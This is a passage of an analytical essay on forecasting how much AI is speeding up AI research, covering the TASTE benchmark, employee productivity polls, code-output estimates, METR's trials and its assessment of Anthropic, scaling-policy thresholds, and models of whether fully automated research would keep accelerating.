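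Choosing what to work on may be the hardest part to automate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels on 60% of the pairs (about 55), compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would get that many right roughly one time in 25, and since this was the best of several models, its score is hard to distinguish from luck. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test on newer models. Two scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

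The models of late 2026 showed no sign of progress on TASTE while time horizons were growing at record speed. The test has only 92 pairs, so it can't detect small improvements, and its labels record what experts preferred, which may differ from what would have worked. The human score of 77% suggests that experts often disagree among themselves. TASTE is still the most direct published measurement of the ability that distinguishes a research leader from a good programmer, and the models did poorly on it.

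Another study supports the opposite conclusion. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This was research in the ordinary sense because the agents had to find methods that worked.

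This fits with TASTE because the faults were "well-characterized" (the term in the study's title), meaning that somebody had already identified each one and built a way to measure it. The agents could try a method, quickly see whether the fault had shrunk, and try another. An agent with bad taste can do well this way because it can try many bad ideas for every good one. The study also compares the agents' best methods with the researchers' ideas, which favors whoever can test the most candidates. The models were small, so each test took little compute. When one experiment occupies a large cluster for a month, a team gets only a handful of attempts, and success depends mostly on choosing good ideas to test.

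### Why well-specified tasks may overstate research ability

Benchmarks and reinforcement learning both need tasks that a computer can score, so models get the most practice on the kind of work that benchmarks can measure. Their scores may rise much faster than their ability at everything else, even if nobody trains on the benchmarks themselves.

Specifying a task is also part of the work. Before a METR contractor reads the instructions, someone has chosen a problem, cut it down to a manageable size and decided what counts as success. In research, those decisions often take longer than the execution. A researcher who asks "does this training method make models more honest?" first has to work out how to measure honesty, and may discover after two months that the measure was wrong. A model that excelled at tasks once they were specified would have a very long time horizon, but it could still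 do little to help researchers reach the right questions faster.

Research also offers little of the feedback that helped models so much in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues. A month-long project may provide only one or two clear signals of whether it is going well.

Defenders of the forecast can reasonably reply that messy work may follow the same exponential curve from a lower starting point, since METR found exponential growth in other domains too, with horizons at different levels. A 50-fold gap would then delay the forecast by about 20 months, the time needed for between five and six doublings at the present rate. But nobody has measured a doubling time for open-ended research. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts, which would mean the gap is still widening and can't be converted into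 a fixed delay.

AI companies also don't have to automate the whole job at once. People can choose the problems and build the measurements, then hand the search to thousands of agents, as in the study of alignment failures. How much that speeds up research depends on how much of the work people can turn into well-specified tasks and how long it takes them to specify those tasks.

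## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

AI already does much of the work inside the companies that build it, so forecasters don't have to infer the speed-up from test scores. They can use four kinds of evidence, listed roughly from weakest to strongest: employees' estimates of how much more they get done with AI, company counts of the code employees produce, experiments comparing people working with and without AI, and outside evaluators' measurements of how quickly a company's models improve. These don't all measure the same quantity.

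### Labour uplift and acceleration

Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of human researchers, and acceleration is the ratio of the overall rate of AI progress to its earlier rate. Acceleration is smaller than the uplift behind it because a researcher who writes code four times as fast still waits just as long for a training run to finish.

"Four times as productive" can mean several things, as Ryan Greenblatt pointed out in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Greenblatt prefers a strict definition of labour uplift: the X at which a company would be equally happy keeping its AI tools or losing them and having its staff do everything X times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. Having X times as many employees is worth less, because people have to coordinate and some work has to happen in sequence.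 Asking how long last week's work would have taken without AI tends to give a higher number, because the week included tasks that people did only because AI made them easy. The share of code that AI writes is hard to convert into any of these measures.

To get from uplift to acceleration, forecasters often use a Cobb-Douglas function, an economist's formula for output that needs more than one input:

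S = L^a × K^(1−a)

Here S is the speed of software progress relative to before, L is the labour uplift, K is the equivalent increase in compute for experiments, and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters. If L and K both double, S doubles. If only L doubles and a is 0.5, S rises by a factor of 1.4, because researchers work faster but have no more compute for experiments.

Greenblatt sets a at 0.55, so a labour uplift of 4 speeds up software progress by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15. Greenblatt also attributes a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. The overall acceleration is therefore

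2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

By the same formula, doubling the overall pace requires an uplift of about 5.3. But Greenblatt considers values of a from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. A doubling would require an uplift of 3.7 if a is 0.7 and about 21 if a is 0.3.

### What employees report

Anthropic has asked its staff about their productivity several times. The earliest figures below come from *wunan's shortform* on LessWrong. The February 2026 figures come from Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the March figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the October figures from Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

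| Date | Model | Who answered | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Heavy users | Median 2×, mean over 3× |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Researchers | Median 2×, mean 2.5× |
| March 2026 | Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | Median about 4× |
| October 2026 | The best internal model | Staff voting with emoji on Slack | Mean about 12× |

The respondents and the questions changed between polls, so the rise from 2 to 12 is not a reliable measure of the trend. The March poll had the most careful wording of the four. It asked how much more people produced on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work they took on only because of AI. Anthropic still expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower than 4. Greenblatt thought it was much lower, at about 1.55, and believed well-informed Anthropic employees would privately give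 a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. The disagreement matters a great deal for a forecast, since an uplift of 4 gives an acceleration of 1.75 in Greenblatt's formula and 1.55 gives less than 1.2.

In May 2026 METR criticised another Anthropic survey, which the company had relied on for a safety decision. In its February risk report, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate research, mainly because 16 employees had said so. Anthropic had asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which meant anything below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would have ticked the same box. Staff could also see from the survey's title and first line which safety level Anthropic wanted to rule in or out.

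Five of the 16 first chose a higher answer, and Anthropic sent follow-up messages only to them. Four then settled on "unlikely", and the fifth never answered the question directly. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepts that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests of the model and the lack of any report, after months of public use, that it had automated a field of research. METR also objects to the logic, arguing that AI that does all the engineering, experiments and analysis could speed up progress enormously even if people still choose the direction of research.

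The faults in that survey would make AI look weaker than it is. Productivity polls make it look stronger, because people tend to report how much faster a task went, even if the task was hardly worth doing. METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers from February to April. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard. It would have taken much longer to build without AI, but the project didn't really need it.

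Looking back, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x a year later. Even these answers may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could review public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who know how badly people estimate these gains, reported the smallest of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers about the value their teams produce instead of asking individuals about their own speed.

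### Eight times as much code

Code output can be measured from records instead of people's memories. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and internal systems. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in an earlier period, which Anthropic gives as 2021 to 2025 in one place and as 2024 in another. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and then climbed, so including 2025 would raise the baseline and make an eightfold rise slightly more impressive.

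Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save four years of work, because Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to make them.

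In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to infer labour uplift from the eightfold rise. Kwa used the Cobb-Douglas formula again, this time with a researcher's own work as the output, and code and everything else as the inputs. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, the uplift is

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Extra code might be nearly worthless if the other half of the job hasn't sped up. Kwa tested this by varying the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one input makes up for a lack of the other.

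| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 (good substitutes) | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for the rest of the job. If extra code is of little use by itself, sensible researchers will spend less time on it, so an eightfold rise in code output means that AI has made each hour of coding far more productive and freed most of the day for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend nearly all their time on it, and much of the rise comes from more hours spent coding. These effects cancel almost exactly when output rises by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to the eightfold rise.

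The calculation assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Either assumption could be wrong, since people may write code because it has become fun, and AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by 1.83, Kwa's rough central figure, gives 4.4. Kwa also adjusted for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, and the two adjustments together lower the uplift to about 2. But if AI makes the rest of a researcher's job even 1.3 times as fast, the original estimate rises to 3.2.

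Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and notes that others at METR disagree. Greenblatt's formula converts this to an acceleration of about 1.4. That is compatible with Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, which put the acceleration "well short of" a doubling. The system card also said AI was mostly speeding up engineering, not research judgement.

### Controlled trials

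In principle, a randomised trial avoids the problems of faulty memory and worthless code. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks they intended to do on their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. This error of around 40 percentage points is the main reason to distrust every survey above. However, Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with the tools, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff.

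METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken literally, the new results show a modest gain or none, since both intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they kept certain tasks out of the trial because they might have to do them without AI. One developer reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

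Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours without AI. AI reduces the time by 4% on eight of them and to 2 hours each on the other two. If the developer enters only the first eight in the trial, the trial measures a time saving of 4%, but the saving over all ten tasks is 21%, because the total falls from 200 hours to about 158.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers now ran several agents at once while working on something else, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but that the trial gave only very weak evidence of how much. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials that assign each developer to work with or without AI throughout. Such trials will become more expensive as AI improves, because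 developers will still have to do some of the work the slower way, without AI.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how fast people write software for open-source projects. How much that software contributes to better AI models depends on compute, the choice of experiments and whether the experiments work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An evaluator can avoid these problems by measuring how fast a company's models improve. If AI speeds up research, they should improve faster than before, but it is difficult to determine the cause of any such increase.

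On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

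Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
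| The same index with other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, with 1.3× or 3× no surprise |

The interval in the first row is too narrow to use alone. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR got the wider range in the second row by changing its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. A range of about 1.1 to 2.9 is therefore a better starting point for a forecaster who relies on the index.

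METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast. It also cautions that Anthropic's models are close to the top score on many of the benchmarks.

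Evidence of a lasting change has strengthened since the spring. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Todd noted that the model represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's index in only two months. He thought the most likely explanations were a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or one unusually large training run. METR has since seen newer internal models that continue the faster trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which is consistent with the modest training compute Anthropic later disclosed. Anthropic may still have been catching up with its rivals.

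AI's share of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR thinks that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 but that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%. If the pace of progress has doubled and 80% of the increase is due to AI, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. The interviews gave some support to both AI and other causes. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and there was no consensus among Anthropic's staff.

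The acceleration METR measured came mainly from people working with AI. METR reported that models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on their own, although researchers described "signs of life".

### What readers cannot check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

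Readers can therefore judge the trend in the index, but not METR's reasons for believing it. They lack an estimate of algorithmic progress, which would help show whether the models really needed less compute to train or only got better at the benchmarks. They also lack the reasons for the 80% figure and the details that would show whether a shortage of chips or good ideas is about to slow the company down. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

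Readers have some reason to trust that judgement. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. It disclosed that Anthropic had offered one member of the team a job, which that person declined, and a colleague without this conflict of interest reviewed the member's work. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of the conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. But METR depends on companies for access and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its access in future. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities research, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

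### Working back to labour uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) asked what METR's result implies about the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Suppose algorithms used to provide two-thirds of the yearly growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, and training compute provided the other third. If total growth doubles while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the contribution from algorithms must rise from 2/3 to 5/3 of the old total, which means algorithmic progress is 2.5 times as fast. If algorithms provided only half of the old growth, their progress must be 3 times as fast. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress is 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the acceleration is uncertain and AI may not have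 caused all of it.

The next step is to apply the Cobb-Douglas formula with labour and experiment compute weighted equally, so a = 0.5. If compute is unchanged, S = L^0.5, where S is the speedup in software progress and L is the labour uplift, so L = S². Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

Cotra then adjusts for ideas becoming harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute was just enough to offset the rising difficulty and keep progress steady. A company that progresses twice as fast uses up its easy ideas twice as fast, but keeps hiring at roughly the old rate. The uplift AI must provide to sustain the faster pace therefore keeps growing, and Cotra estimates that it reaches about 10 after several months. An uplift of 10 would be like giving every researcher ten days for each day that passed outside the company,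 which is worth far more than giving each of them nine assistants.

Cotra found that this fits surprisingly well with the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October. The match only weakly supports the calculation, because METR treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence and a different value of a would fit them equally well. If a is 0.37, which is within Greenblatt's plausible range, a 12-fold uplift makes software progress 2.5 times as fast, before accounting for new ideas getting harder to find.

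The required uplift also depends heavily on which acceleration one starts from. The figures below use Cotra's method with a two-thirds share for algorithms. They assume that AI causes all of the acceleration, and they omit the adjustment for harder ideas.

| Overall acceleration | Speed of algorithmic progress | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.45× | 2.1× |
| 1.4× | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 1.9× | 2.35× | 5.5× |
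| 2× | 2.5× | 6.3× |
| 3× | 4× | 16× |

Squaring magnifies the uncertainty, so METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes 2 to 16. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 from the code data is close to the value in the row for 1.4, the figure METR got when it included all developers. However, Kwa counted only help with coding, and Anthropic's models improved between the spring and October, so an uplift of 5 or 6 by October does not conflict with that estimate. An uplift of 10 is harder to support without the staff polls.

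Others have estimated the uplift needed to double the pace of progress. Greenblatt puts it at 5.3 and understands that the AI Futures Project's model gives about 8. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, which would be about 40 if it was referring to the 4-fold gain from its poll. Redwood Research was very sceptical of that number. METR's result is also evidence against it, since progress seems to have roughly doubled while even the staff's own estimate of the uplift is only 12. The number matters because a company that believes it needs an uplift of 40 will expect a long warning period before AI doubles its pace.

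### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra explains that under the version that took effect in July 2026, the company meets this threshold if progress in capabilities is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to more compute or other inputs.

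Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic, in the public version of its August risk report, acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than a doubling. Anthropic was less definite in the private version. According to Brinsa, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but said its speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and it was right, because nobody can measure this quantity well enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

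METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the larger assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which Anthropic intends as an early warning. In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the form a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from the policy and METR's findings that Anthropic had already met it.

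That conclusion is reasonable but depends on the baseline. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, while METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If that average includes a slow stretch, the acceleration by Anthropic's definition is lower than METR's figure. If AI was already helping in 2025, when Anthropic's engineers began to merge more code, the rate without AI was lower than the baseline and the true acceleration is higher. METR's central figures also imply that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of only 1.8, but the policy requires less than a full doubling from AI alone.

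Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rates "High" for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The next level, "Critical", requires either an AI research scientist better than any person or a pace of improvement five times that of 2024, sustained for several months. One assistant each would at most double the company's research labour, and in Greenblatt's formula doubling labour gives an acceleration of only about 1.3. A company could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" long before Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration".

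OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached a milestone in automating research, with agents taking on complex tasks and speeding up experiments across its teams (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). The company says its agents now do three days' work for every day its researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). At face value, that is three assistants per researcher, well above the standard for "High". But it is a count of work done, like Anthropic's lines of code, and the agents may spend many of those days on work that OpenAI would never have paid a person to do.

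## Modelling whether automated research would keep accelerating

So far, AI has sped up research that people still direct. Forecasts of superintelligence depend on what happens after AI takes over the research completely, because every improvement in AI then also improves the researchers. Progress could keep getting faster, or it could jump once and then slow down as good ideas run out. Which happens depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder.

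### Counting the automated researchers

To start this loop, AI only has to automate AI research, which Aschenbrenner considered a fairly straightforward job. A researcher reads papers, thinks of questions, runs experiments, interprets the results and starts again, all on a computer. Some of the biggest advances were also very simple, such as residual connections, which just add a layer's input to its output.

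He estimated how many automated researchers the chips of 2027 could run:

1. AI companies would have tens of millions of chips equivalent to the A100, the predecessor of the H100, at a cost of about $1 an hour each.
2. OpenAI charged about $0.03 per 1,000 tokens for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, so a dollar bought 33,000 tokens. At that price, 30 million chips produce about a trillion tokens an hour.
3. A person who thinks at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour.
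4. Dividing a trillion by 6,000 gives about 170 million human equivalents, or 200 million in his rounding. If the companies keep half the chips for experiments, about 100 million remain.

The calculation assumes that a token from the best model of 2027 costs about as much as one from GPT-4 Turbo. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with 4 OOMs more effective compute is about 2 OOMs larger, and each token costs about 2 OOMs more. Aschenbrenner expected better algorithms to cancel that increase, since they supply about half of the growth in effective compute. He acknowledged that gains in training efficiency don't always make a model cheaper to run.

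The total doesn't have to be accurate. If each automated researcher needs 30 times as many tokens because it reasons at length, the total falls from 100 million copies to about 3 million, which is still some 10,000 times the few hundred researchers at a leading laboratory in 2024.

A company could also run fewer copies at higher speed. By one estimate that Aschenbrenner cites, it can replace k³ copies with a single copy that is k² times as fast. With k = 5, a company with 100 million copies working at 5 times human speed could instead run 800,000 copies at 125 times human speed. It would do one-fifth as much thinking in total but get each answer 25 times sooner, which is often worthwhile in research because one result determines what to try next.

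Aschenbrenner estimated that research effort would increase roughly a millionfold, but assumed that this would make algorithmic progress only ten times as fast, mainly because the automated researchers would have to share a limited supply of compute for experiments. A tenfold speedup would compress a decade of progress at 0.5 OOMs a year into one year, for a gain of 5 OOMs. If speed rises as a power of effort, a tenfold speedup from a millionfold increase implies an exponent of 1/6, so doubling the effort speeds up progress by only 12%. Aschenbrenner guessed the factor of ten and did not derive it from data.

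Aschenbrenner also expected the acceleration to come in stages, because the work still done by people limits how much faster a partly automated job can get. If AI does 90% of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the job gets at most ten times faster. If AI does 70%, the limit is 3.3 times. He thought that systems with serious blind spots would speed up work by 1.5 to 2 times around 2026 or 2027, and that systems able to automate more than 90% of research would speed it up at least threefold. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October 2026 fits the first of these stages well.

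### A model of the loop

A tenfold acceleration at the start doesn't determine what happens next. For that, forecasters use a model in which A is software efficiency, the amount of AI work a company gets from a given amount of hardware, and Q is all the research effort so far. In suitable units,

A = Q^r

so each doubling of cumulative effort doubles efficiency r times. The exponent r is called the returns to software research.

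Once AI does all the research, the size of the workforce depends on the number of chips and on A. If the number of chips is fixed, the amount of research done each month is proportional to A. Suppose the researchers have just doubled A and want to double it again. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last one, because ideas have become harder to find. But the workforce is now twice as productive, so the time required changes by a factor of

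2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much effort as the one before, but the workforce has also doubled, so the work takes about 11% less time. At r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much effort and takes about 35% longer. At r = 1, the effort needed and the workforce both double, so every doubling takes equally long.

The difference grows quickly. The table starts from Aschenbrenner's tenfold acceleration, which makes the first doubling take about 22 days:

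| r | Tenth doubling | Gain in the first year | Time to gain 5 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 319 days | 1.9 OOMs | 24 years |
| 1 | 22 days | 5 OOMs | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 8 days | Unlimited | Under 6 months |

Aschenbrenner's decade of progress in a year therefore corresponds to a tenfold acceleration with r = 1. At r = 0.7, the researchers still make nearly four years' worth of progress in the first year, but progress slows to its old rate after about 19 months. Aschenbrenner similarly argued that even if the loop can't sustain itself, a millionfold increase in research effort could produce several orders of magnitude of progress before it fades.

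At r = 1.2 the formula gives infinite efficiency after less than seven months, so it must stop holding before then. Aschenbrenner noted that 25 orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress beyond GPT-4 are clearly impossible, because a developer could then train a GPT-4-level model with a handful of arithmetic operations. As software approaches its limits, r has to fall. He thought 5 orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 were plausible, partly because people learn from far less data than language models do.

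The model also assumes that AI does all of the research, that the number of chips stays fixed, and that only research labour is scarce. It therefore predicts too much progress if researchers have to wait for experiments or training runs, and too little if hardware keeps improving. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two further loops, in which AI designs better chips and helps to produce more of them. Even ordinary growth in hardware makes a large difference. If the number of chips grows by 0.5 OOMs a year and r is 0.7, software efficiency eventually grows by 0.7 / 0.3 × 0.5, or about 1.2 OOMs a year, more than twice Aschenbrenner's trend. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates this kind of lasting speed-up, which doesn't require an explosion.

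### Duplicated work and the length of each cycle

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the model to Jones's 1995 theory of economic growth. In Jones's equation, the constant λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and is 1 if nobody does. A second constant, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

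Duplicated work also affects how sharply progress accelerates, even for a given r. If r is 2 and the copies never duplicate each other's work, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last. Aschenbrenner's tenfold acceleration from a millionfold increase in effort implies a λ of only 1/6, and with the same r, each doubling then takes only 6% less time.

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a company improves its models in cycles. It finds better methods, builds them into a new system and then puts that system to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the length of one cycle the generation time and proves that efficiency can't become infinite within a finite time unless the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero.

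Suppose each cycle takes a month and raises A by A². Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five months. If the same rule applies continuously, A becomes infinite after one month. The monthly cycle keeps A finite, but a 3.3-million-fold gain in five months would still be an intelligence explosion by any ordinary standard. The theorem matters more for a forecaster who uses the date at which the formula becomes infinite as the date of superintelligence, because that date may be much too early.

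The paper also points out that the equation describes an explosion of efficiency. A company with very efficient software could run an enormous number of human-level researchers without any of them being smarter than a person. Since these researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, the paper treats the model as something of a lower bound. But intelligence, unlike efficiency, has no natural unit, as Lewis objected. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly on the usual Elo rating scale but exponentially in their odds of winning.

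### Estimates of the returns to research

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, built at Open Philanthropy, was the forerunner of these calculations. In the model, better software makes the same hardware do more work, which speeds up software research, and this loop can either accelerate or slow down. The model estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. A reader's summary in the comments on the LessWrong essay *The AI explosion might never happen* gives a median of 2.9 years and an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. The interval is wide enough to include both Aschenbrenner's forecast and a much more gradual change.

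Aschenbrenner's own estimate of r takes only a few lines. At 0.5 OOMs a year, algorithmic efficiency grows 100-fold in four years. He thought the research effort at a leading laboratory had grown about tenfold over a similar period, from tens of people to hundreds. Then

r = log 100 / log 10 = 2

This uses each year's effort instead of the cumulative total, which makes little difference when both have grown steadily for long enough. He added that Epoch AI's statistical work had also found returns high enough to favour explosive growth.

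In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) focused on returns to research and concluded that they could be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation, even without more hardware. The simple model leaves out the months that training takes and the cost of experiments, but they thought AI researchers might find ways around both obstacles.

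Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, then estimated how much progress such a loop would produce. They combined r with the speed-up at the moment of full automation and the distance to the limits of software, and gave about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. Like the model above, theirs holds compute for experiments fixed and lets AI labour grow in proportion to software efficiency. They call their work "a back-of-the-envelope calculation" and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

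### Why past data leave r uncertain

We can't tell from the history of AI whether r is above 1, because the number of researchers and computing power increased together. Aschenbrenner's estimate attributes all the progress to the growth in researchers. Suppose instead that experiment compute grew 100-fold over the same four years and mattered as much as labour. Total input then grew by 10^0.5 × 100^0.5, or about 32-fold, under the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights. The returns to this combined input are log 100 / log 32, or about 1.33. But if the number of chips stays fixed after automation, only the labour half of the input keeps growing, so the relevant r is half of 1.33, or about 0.67.

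The result also depends on how fast algorithms have really improved:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r, if only labour matters | r on fixed hardware, if experiments matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8× (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 3.2× (Aschenbrenner's trend) | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 3.1 | 1.0 |

All six values use the same guess of a tenfold increase in research effort, and they fall on both sides of the threshold. The guess is doubtful because a laboratory's headcount leaves out ideas that it takes from universities and competitors, and because nobody knows how to compare a new recruit with one of the field's best researchers. If effort grew 30-fold instead, the middle value in the second column is about 1.35 rather than 2.0.

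More data of the same kind wouldn't help much. When staff, compute and efficiency all grow at steady rates, many combinations of weights and returns fit the data equally well. Telling them apart would require periods when only staff or only compute changed, and leading AI companies have had few of those. If some algorithms only help in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, then some of the past gains attributed to researchers wouldn't have appeared on fixed hardware.

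Even a perfect estimate of r would describe human researchers whose number grew tenfold or a hundredfold, while forecasters apply it to AI researchers whose number grows a millionfold. A defensible forecast therefore spreads probability over values of r well below and well above 1. Anyone who reports a single date from such a model should also report how that date changes when r falls from 1.2 to 0.7.

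### The sceptical case

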